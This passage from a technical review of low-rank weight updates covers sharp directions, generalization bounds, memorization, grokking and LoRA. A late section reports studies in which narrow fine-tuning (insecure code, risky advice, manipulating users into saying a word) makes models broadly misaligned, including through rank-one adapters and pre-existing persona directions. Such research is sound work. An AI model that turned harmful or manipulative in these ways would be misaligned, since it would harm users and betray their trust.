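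Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, worked out when this happens for quadratic losses. Take a direction with curvature λ, in which the weights are a distance c from the minimum and the gradient noise has variance κ². A step along it lowers the expected loss only if

η < 2λc² / (λ²c² + κ²)

(This follows from expanding the loss after one step. The general formula in the paper has an extra factor of λ in one term, which looks like a misprint.) In the valley example, the limit is about 0.0001 for x and 0.32 for y. The noise has pushed x to the distance at which steps of 0.0001 no longer help on average, while steps thousands of times larger could still help along y. Deng and colleagues' theory assumes that the sharp directions make up a fixed share of all directions as the model grows, which differs from having ten sharp directions among 90,000.

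Later experiments agree with Song and colleagues. In *BSFA* (2025), resizing the updates in the sharpest directions partway through training hardly affected its speed, but resizing the updates in the other directions affected it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same difference when several machines train separately and periodically average their weights.

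But the sharp directions can't safely be left out from the start. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained without them from the first step often became unstable at larger learning rates. One possible reason is that, in the valley, weights that begin high on a steep wall or drift up one can only be brought down by a step along x.

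Momentum and Adam seem to shift movement away from the sharpest directions. Song and colleagues measured how far a transformer moved per unit of gradient, averaged over its first 1,000 full-batch steps. For plain gradient descent, this ratio is the learning rate, 0.01, in every direction. Adding momentum lowered it to 0.007 in the sharpest directions and raised it to 0.083 in the rest. With Adam and momentum, it was 0.0004 in the sharpest directions and 2.66 in the rest. Across their experiments, training was faster when movement outside the sharpest directions was larger.

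### Curvature directions and singular directions

All of this is consistent with the results for low-rank MLPs, because curvature directions differ from singular directions. A singular direction belongs to a single weight matrix, whereas a curvature direction specifies a change to every weight in the network at once, and the change to any one layer's weights can be a matrix of any rank.

Suppose the valley's coordinates, x and y, are the two entries of a 1 × 2 weight matrix. Any update to this matrix has rank at most one, but training only along the sharpest direction still fails because y has to change too.

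The same applies in larger networks. With ten classes, the active block of a square matrix is 20 × 20, so it has 400 dimensions in each layer. Training a low-rank MLP can change the weights along all of them, including many along which the loss curves only gently. Song and colleagues allowed only ten dimensions for the whole network. Their experiment refutes the idea that training can continue in only the K sharpest directions, but it doesn't test whether each matrix needs more than 2K singular directions.

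### Testing the directions that barely move

Belrose and Scherlis tested the idea more directly, in an MLP small enough that they could differentiate through the whole training run. The network had 64 hidden units and 4,810 parameters, and learned to classify 8 × 8 images of digits. They computed how each final parameter would respond to a small change in each starting parameter, and took the SVD of the resulting 4,810 × 4,810 matrix.

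About 3,000 of its singular values were extremely close to 1, with nearly identical input and output directions. If someone nudges the starting weights along one of these directions, the nudge survives training almost unchanged. The weights also moved little along them. (Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the "bulk", a word that Song and colleagues use for everything outside the K sharpest directions.)

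Training only in these directions failed until the subspace had about 4,000 of the 4,810 dimensions, and by then it included many other directions. Training only in the remaining directions worked essentially as well as ordinary training. Even about 300 dimensions were enough when Belrose and Scherlis chose the ones in which training most strongly damped a nudge.

In this network, the directions that barely moved could be left out, but finding them required a complete training run and far more computation than the run itself. They might be reusable, because networks with different random starts, and even one trained on shuffled labels, had strongly overlapping sets of these directions. The input data mattered much more, and a network trained on white noise had almost no such directions.

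### Deleting directions after training

After training, one can truncate either the accumulated update or the weights themselves to rank k. Truncating the update removes all but the k largest components of the change and leaves the starting weights intact, while truncating the weights also removes most of the starting matrix.

Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix starts with random entries whose singular values range from 0 to 2, and training adds a single outer product with singular value 1. Truncating the update to rank one loses nothing, but truncating the trained weights to rank one loses nearly everything, including most of what the network learned, because an addition of this size doesn't stand out among the random singular values. The two truncations give nearly the same result only when the starting weights are tiny, as in the small copies of deep linear networks. They differ most in fine-tuning,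 where the starting matrix holds everything the model learned in pretraining.

Yunis et al. and Jaiswal et al. truncated the weights rather than the accumulated update, so their results don't show whether the update's small components matter. The rank-one tests after reinforcement learning do truncate the update, but they also enlarge the part that remains.

Singular values are an imperfect guide to what is safe to delete from either matrix, because a direction's contribution to the output also depends on the size of the inputs along it. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, and its typical inputs have size 0.01 along the first input direction and 10 along the second. The first direction then contributes 0.1 to the output and the second contributes 1, so deleting the smaller singular value removes most of the output.

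The choice of inputs also limits what a test after deletion can show. Belrose and Scherlis shifted the trained weights of their small MLP along the directions that had barely moved, and its predictions on ordinary test digits hardly changed. On white-noise images, these shifts affected its predictions about as much as shifts along any other directions, and they also had a clear effect on digits with inverted colors.

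A pixel that is blank in every training image would produce this pattern. Its weights receive no gradient, so they keep their random starting values, and they have no effect on any image where the pixel is blank. They do affect the prediction when an unfamiliar image lights up the pixel, so deleting them would change the network's response to that image, even though its results on ordinary digits would stay the same.

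## What does the pattern say about a model's effective capacity?

A network's representational capacity is the set of functions its architecture can compute under some choice of weights, and its effective capacity is the subset that a particular training procedure reaches on particular data. Low-rank updates are evidence only about effective capacity. If training changed a matrix in only 20 directions, the matrix could still change in the others, and different data might have changed those too.

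### How many numbers does a low-rank update contain?

A 768 × 768 weight matrix, the size of an attention matrix in ViT-B, has 589,824 entries. Suppose training on ten classes gives it an update of rank exactly 20, the 2K of the linear theorem. We can write that update as BA, where B has 20 columns and A has 20 rows, which takes 30,720 numbers. But (BR)(R⁻¹A) is the same update for any invertible 20 × 20 matrix R, so 400 of those numbers are redundant, which leaves 30,320 degrees of freedom. In general, an m × n matrix of rank r has r(m + n − r) degrees of freedom.

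If we already know the 20 input and 20 output directions, the 400 entries of the 20 × 20 matrix M in UMVᵀ are enough to specify the update. The other 29,920 numbers only specify the two subspaces that these directions span.

The count of 400 is therefore valid only if someone can work out U and V without running the training. If they come from an SVD of the finished update, the right count is 30,320. In a deep linear network, the starting weights and the first gradient are enough to find U and V, and they were nearly enough in the MLPs that Xu and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown this for transformers, and Balzano and colleagues describe the theory as almost entirely limited to deep linear networks.

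Even in the linear case, the 400 numbers understate how much the network learned from the data. With a small orthogonal initialization, the first gradient is almost exactly −PᵀΦQᵀ, where P and Q are scaled rotations. This is the target matrix in rotated coordinates, so U and V already contain much of what the network has to learn. The 400 numbers count only what remains to be learned after that first gradient, which is computed on the whole dataset.

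### From low rank to generalization

Low-rank updates may help explain why networks do well on unseen data. A low-rank update takes fewer numbers to specify than a full-rank one, so training chooses among fewer candidate networks. With fewer candidates, training is less likely to find one that fits the examples by luck, so good training accuracy is more likely to carry over to new data.

A standard bound makes this precise. Suppose b bits specify the trained network, and someone fixed the list of 2ᵇ candidates before seeing the N training examples. Then, with 95% probability, the test error exceeds the training error by at most

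√((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

The table applies this to one matrix, with 16 bits for each number and 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10.

| What is free to vary | Numbers | Bits | Largest gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 589,824 | 9.4 million | 809 |
| A rank-20 update | 30,320 | 485,000 | 183 |
| A rank-20 update in known subspaces | 400 | 6,400 | 21 |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the top two limits don't constrain it. The last one does, but it requires subspaces chosen independently of the training examples, and the first gradient depends on those examples' labels. Computing that gradient from a separate set of images would fix the problem. With ten such matrices, the limit would be 67 points.

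The table also assumes that each number is stored in 16 bits. Rank limits how many numbers an update contains but not how much information each number can store. In an extreme case, the sign of sin(ax) has a single adjustable number, a, but whatever labels we choose for the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some value of a produces them, however many points there are. In ReLU networks, the number of parameters does limit which labels the network can fit, even if each parameter has unlimited precision. But real updates are only approximately low-rank. Dropping their small singular values changes the output by an amount that later layers can amplify, so a bound on capacity has to take the size of the weights into account.

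Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, prove a bound that handles both cases. If every layer has exactly low rank, the gap between test and training loss is at most about

√( L × Σ (w_l + w_{l−1}) r_l / N )

where L is the number of layers, w_l the width of layer l and r_l its rank. This ignores constants and logarithmic factors, including those that contain the norms. For a 768 × 768 matrix of rank 20, the term inside the sum is 30,720, nearly the count of degrees of freedom.

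For approximately low-rank matrices, the proof splits each matrix at a singular-value threshold, counting parameters for the part above it and using the small norm of the part below. The result depends on a number p between 0 and 2, which one can choose after training. Each layer contributes the product of a measure of its rank, a power of its width (w_l + w_{l−1}), and a power of the "norm product", which is the largest input length times the spectral norms of all the layers.

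| p | Measure of rank | Power of width | Power of norm product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact rank | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Nuclear rank to the power ⅔ | 4/3 | ⅔ |
| 2 | Square root of stable rank | 3/2 | 1 |

So a low stable rank does help, but a large norm can cancel the benefit. Consider the two 100 × 100 matrices from the first section, with inputs of length 1 and other layers of norm 1. For the halving matrix, p = ½ gives a contribution of about 1,500, compared with 20,000 for exact rank. The spiked matrix, with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, has a stable rank of only 2. But because its norm is 10, the contribution rises from 20,000 at p = 0 to about 40,000 at p = 2, so its low stable rank gives no improvement over the bound for exact rank.

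The theorem also allows subtracting a reference matrix, chosen in advance, from each layer's weights. If that matrix is W(0), the rank in the bound becomes the rank of the accumulated update. Ledent and colleagues usually get better results by subtracting nothing, which suits networks whose weights are close to low rank. Subtracting W(0) would make far more sense in fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter.

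At realistic sizes, the bound is still too loose to explain anything. For four 768 × 768 layers of rank 20, it drops below 1 only with more than 491,520 examples, about ten times as many as CIFAR-10 has, and the hidden factors raise that number further. Full-rank layers would need 18.9 million examples, about 38 times as many as the rank-20 layers.

*On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) derives another bound, which scales as √(L²r²h) for networks of width h. Ledent and colleagues observe that a recent bound with this scaling also contains a constant of at least 11 raised to the power L, which exceeds 14,000 for four layers. They say the informative bounds for practical networks come from other techniques, such as compressing the trained network or using part of the data to choose the reference point.

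### Does rank rise when a network memorizes?

Low-rank updates don't seem to reflect a limit on what training can reach, because networks can also learn tasks that need changes in more directions. For example, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image classifiers can fit randomly assigned labels, which requires memorizing the individual examples.

Random labels for 50,000 images, drawn from ten classes, contain about 166,000 bits. An update confined to known 20-dimensional subspaces holds 6,400 bits per matrix at 16-bit precision, so storing the labels would take 26 such matrices. If a network memorizes the labels with fewer matrices, its updates must either span more directions or use directions that depend on the labels.

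Testing which of these happens requires a nonlinear network. Deep linear classifiers are unsuitable because their 2K limit holds for any labels, and they usually can't fit random labels once the examples far outnumber the input dimensions.

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis and colleagues trained an MLP, a VGG network and an LSTM on true labels and again on random ones, with a constant learning rate. The MLP reached zero training error both times, but its middle layers ended with low effective rank when the labels were true and much higher rank when they were random. The other two networks showed the same difference, though it was weaker in the VGG network, and the LSTM didn't fit the random labels perfectly.

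These plots show the weights W(t) rather than the accumulated update. Still, the MLP started from the same kind of random initialization in both cases and appears to have had no weight decay, so the difference must come from what training added. The number of classes was also the same. The low rank seen with true labels therefore reflects the regularity of the task, and the same architecture and optimizer can produce higher-rank weights when fitting the labels requires it.

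Gradients change in a similar way. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracks how the gradients from individual examples spread across directions when some labels are wrong. While the network memorizes the wrong labels, they spread the gradients into directions that were barely used before, so the gradients' effective rank rises. Once the network has fitted these labels, the rank collapses again. A low-rank gradient late in training therefore doesn't show that the network has memorized little.

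Memorized solutions also depend heavily on the starting weights. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) finds that networks which perfectly fit the same random labels make substantially different predictions on new images, so the labels evidently leave most of the function each network learns undetermined.

Imposing a rank limit on a weight update does restrict how much the model can learn. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning data. High-rank adapters followed the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that correlated with their rank, as if they had run out of capacity. A network trained without a rank limit has no such constraint, even if its update turns out to be low-rank.

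### Rank and delayed generalization

In grokking, a network memorizes before it generalizes, so the two stages can be compared within a single run. Yunis and colleagues saw validation error and effective rank drop together in both the modular-addition transformer and a 12-layer MLP trained on MNIST.

The timing differs on other tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks a transformer's query matrix on two tasks, Dyck, which is about balanced brackets, and SCAN, which is about translating commands into actions. On Dyck, the three largest singular values started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. After 20,000 steps with weight decay, one run had a leading value of 1.24 and a second value below 0.001. Without weight decay, the gap between the top two never exceeded 0.14. On SCAN, the gap grew from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62 with weight decay, and stayed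 below 0.04 without it.

But on both tasks the gap was still small when the network began to generalize, and it grew mostly afterward. Low-rank weights can't have caused the improvement if they appeared later. The paper attributes the low-rank weights to continued weight decay and contrasts this with modular arithmetic, where a dominant singular value is expected before generalization.

The Dyck run also produced low-rank weights through an update that was not low-rank, because training had to cancel most of the starting matrix.

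*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) measures the gap between the second and third singular values of a Gram matrix of updates, in 36 runs on six arithmetic operations. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a similar factor in only one of the other 24. Six of those 24 had the same weight decay as the grokking runs, so weight decay alone doesn't explain the difference.

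The paper presents the shrinking gap as a sign that the updates are concentrating in two directions. That is hard to follow, because a smaller gap means the second and third values have moved closer together. The gap would also shrink if every update became smaller, as expected once a network has solved its task. The measure separates runs that grok from runs that don't, but it is weak evidence about rank.

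Across their larger networks, Yunis and colleagues found a very rough tendency for lower-rank weights to go with better generalization, until weight decay became strong enough to ruin performance. They expect the lowest workable rank to depend on the task. For example, a language model has to store information about rare words, so it may need a higher rank than a model that sorts images into ten classes.

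### Why are the other directions there?

Some people read low-rank updates as evidence that a network has spare capacity and that a smaller one would be enough. Compressed networks that match the original give this reading some support, but only for the task they were tested on. A network cut down to the directions it needs to fit true labels might be unable to memorize random labels, which matters if the real task includes exceptions and rare facts that the network has to memorize.

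Inferring from a high-rank update that a task requires high-rank changes is just as risky. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) measured the weight updates from full fine-tuning of a 3-billion-parameter model on multi-step travel procedures. Across 252 weight matrices, the update had a mean effective rank of 888, and its 128 leading directions held only 42.5% of its squared size. In the MLP matrices, the effective rank was above 1,300, and those directions held 27% to 30%. A lower-rank solution could still exist, as it did for RoBERTa on MNLI, so these measurements alone don't establish the paper's conclusion that the task requires high-rank changes. LoRA's failure to learn the procedures at ranks up to 128 is better evidence for that conclusion.

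Another possibility is that a network needs its width to find a solution, though not to express it. Xu and colleagues' low-rank MLP, which got stuck when it started from random directions, fits this reading. So do "lottery tickets", small subsets of a network's weights that can learn a task almost as well as the whole network. Frankle and Carbin found such subsets in small networks by keeping 1% to 10% of the weights, but they selected those weights by training the whole network first and picking the largest.

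Yunis and colleagues connected lottery tickets to singular directions. They trained VGG-16, selected the weights that were largest at the end, reset the network to the fourth of its 164 passes through the data, and retrained only the selected weights. This selection preserved many of the leading singular directions of the fully trained network. A random selection with the same number of weights in each layer preserved far fewer, and the network retrained from it soon stopped improving. A small subset of the weights was enough to train well, but choosing it required fully training the large network first.

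The form of the trainable parameters matters as well as their number. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's performance suffers more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grows, and that raising the rank doesn't help. Their explanation is that a product of two matrices trains less well than a single matrix.

Low rank may also be an effect of having few classes. Both the linear theorem's limit of 2K and neural collapse suggest this. Neural collapse is a pattern in which the features of all images in a class gather around one point late in training. With C classes, the C points span at most C − 1 dimensions when measured from their common average, so a layer that only has to distinguish them can have rank C − 1. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* uses this to tighten its bound. But the class count can't be the whole explanation, because random labels raised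 the rank without increasing the number of classes.

### Small updates with broad effects

A low-rank update can still change a model's behavior on a wide range of inputs. If a rank-one adapter adds αbaᵀ to a weight matrix W, the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + α(a·x)b

After a rank-one update baᵀ, every input x with a component along a produces some extra output along b, and every later layer can respond to it. If a·x is about the same for all inputs, the adapter adds a nearly constant vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Rank counts the directions in which one matrix changed, so it doesn't determine how many behaviors are affected, which depends on how the rest of the model uses those directions.

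In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a narrow behavior, such as taking risky gambles, and asked them to describe their own tendencies. The training data contained no such descriptions. The researchers compared a rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix in one layer, rank-32 adapters on every matrix, and a single steering vector trained directly. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

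| Trained behavior | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky economic choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The experiment on risky choices used Gemma-2-9B, and its rank-one adapter had about 18,000 parameters. The comparison somewhat favors that adapter because the results are for the best layer in each case. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) likewise finds that one-layer adapters often match or beat all-layer adapters when a model has to draw conclusions that its training data only implied. After training on examples of the function 3x + 2, one-layer adapters did well on questions about the function, while the all-layer adapter learned almost nothing that carried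 over.

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying example. Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues later produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using a 14-billion-parameter model trained on risky financial advice.

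Rao and colleagues also found that superficial features of the data affect the results. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

A higher-rank update can change a model's behavior less broadly than a low-rank one. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and asked it eight open-ended questions about other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% under full fine-tuning. They suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens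 the model's existing general tendency toward bad behavior.

Drake and Eberstadt don't attribute the trend to rank alone, because the rank comparison used one random seed and one main learning rate, and the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss. The trend didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, where the share of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2%. The data also matter, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned.

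*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence that such training draws on something already in the model. It identifies a few activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had almost no effect, leaving the rate at 26.6%, so fine-tuning can evidently produce the same behavior through other weight changes.

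Small updates can also improve useful abilities. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-one adapter on each of 448 matrices in Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of math problems, rose from 83.4% to 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for full fine-tuning. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it rose from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), cutting an adapter from rank 16 to rank 1 left accuracy on spatial puzzles at 98% or higher. Removing the worked solutions from the training data lowered accuracy, so in that experiment the content of the examples mattered more than the rank.

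These models had already learned a great deal in pretraining, so a small update may only need to select among abilities they have. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures an update's size as the fewest bits it can be compressed to while keeping its effect on a particular frozen model. This size depends on the model, so the same update could need more bits with a different one, even though its rank would be unchanged.

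Counting bits also explains why rank one can be enough. In reinforcement learning on math problems, Thinking Machines found that rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of feedback, the model could learn at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of the 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable numbers.
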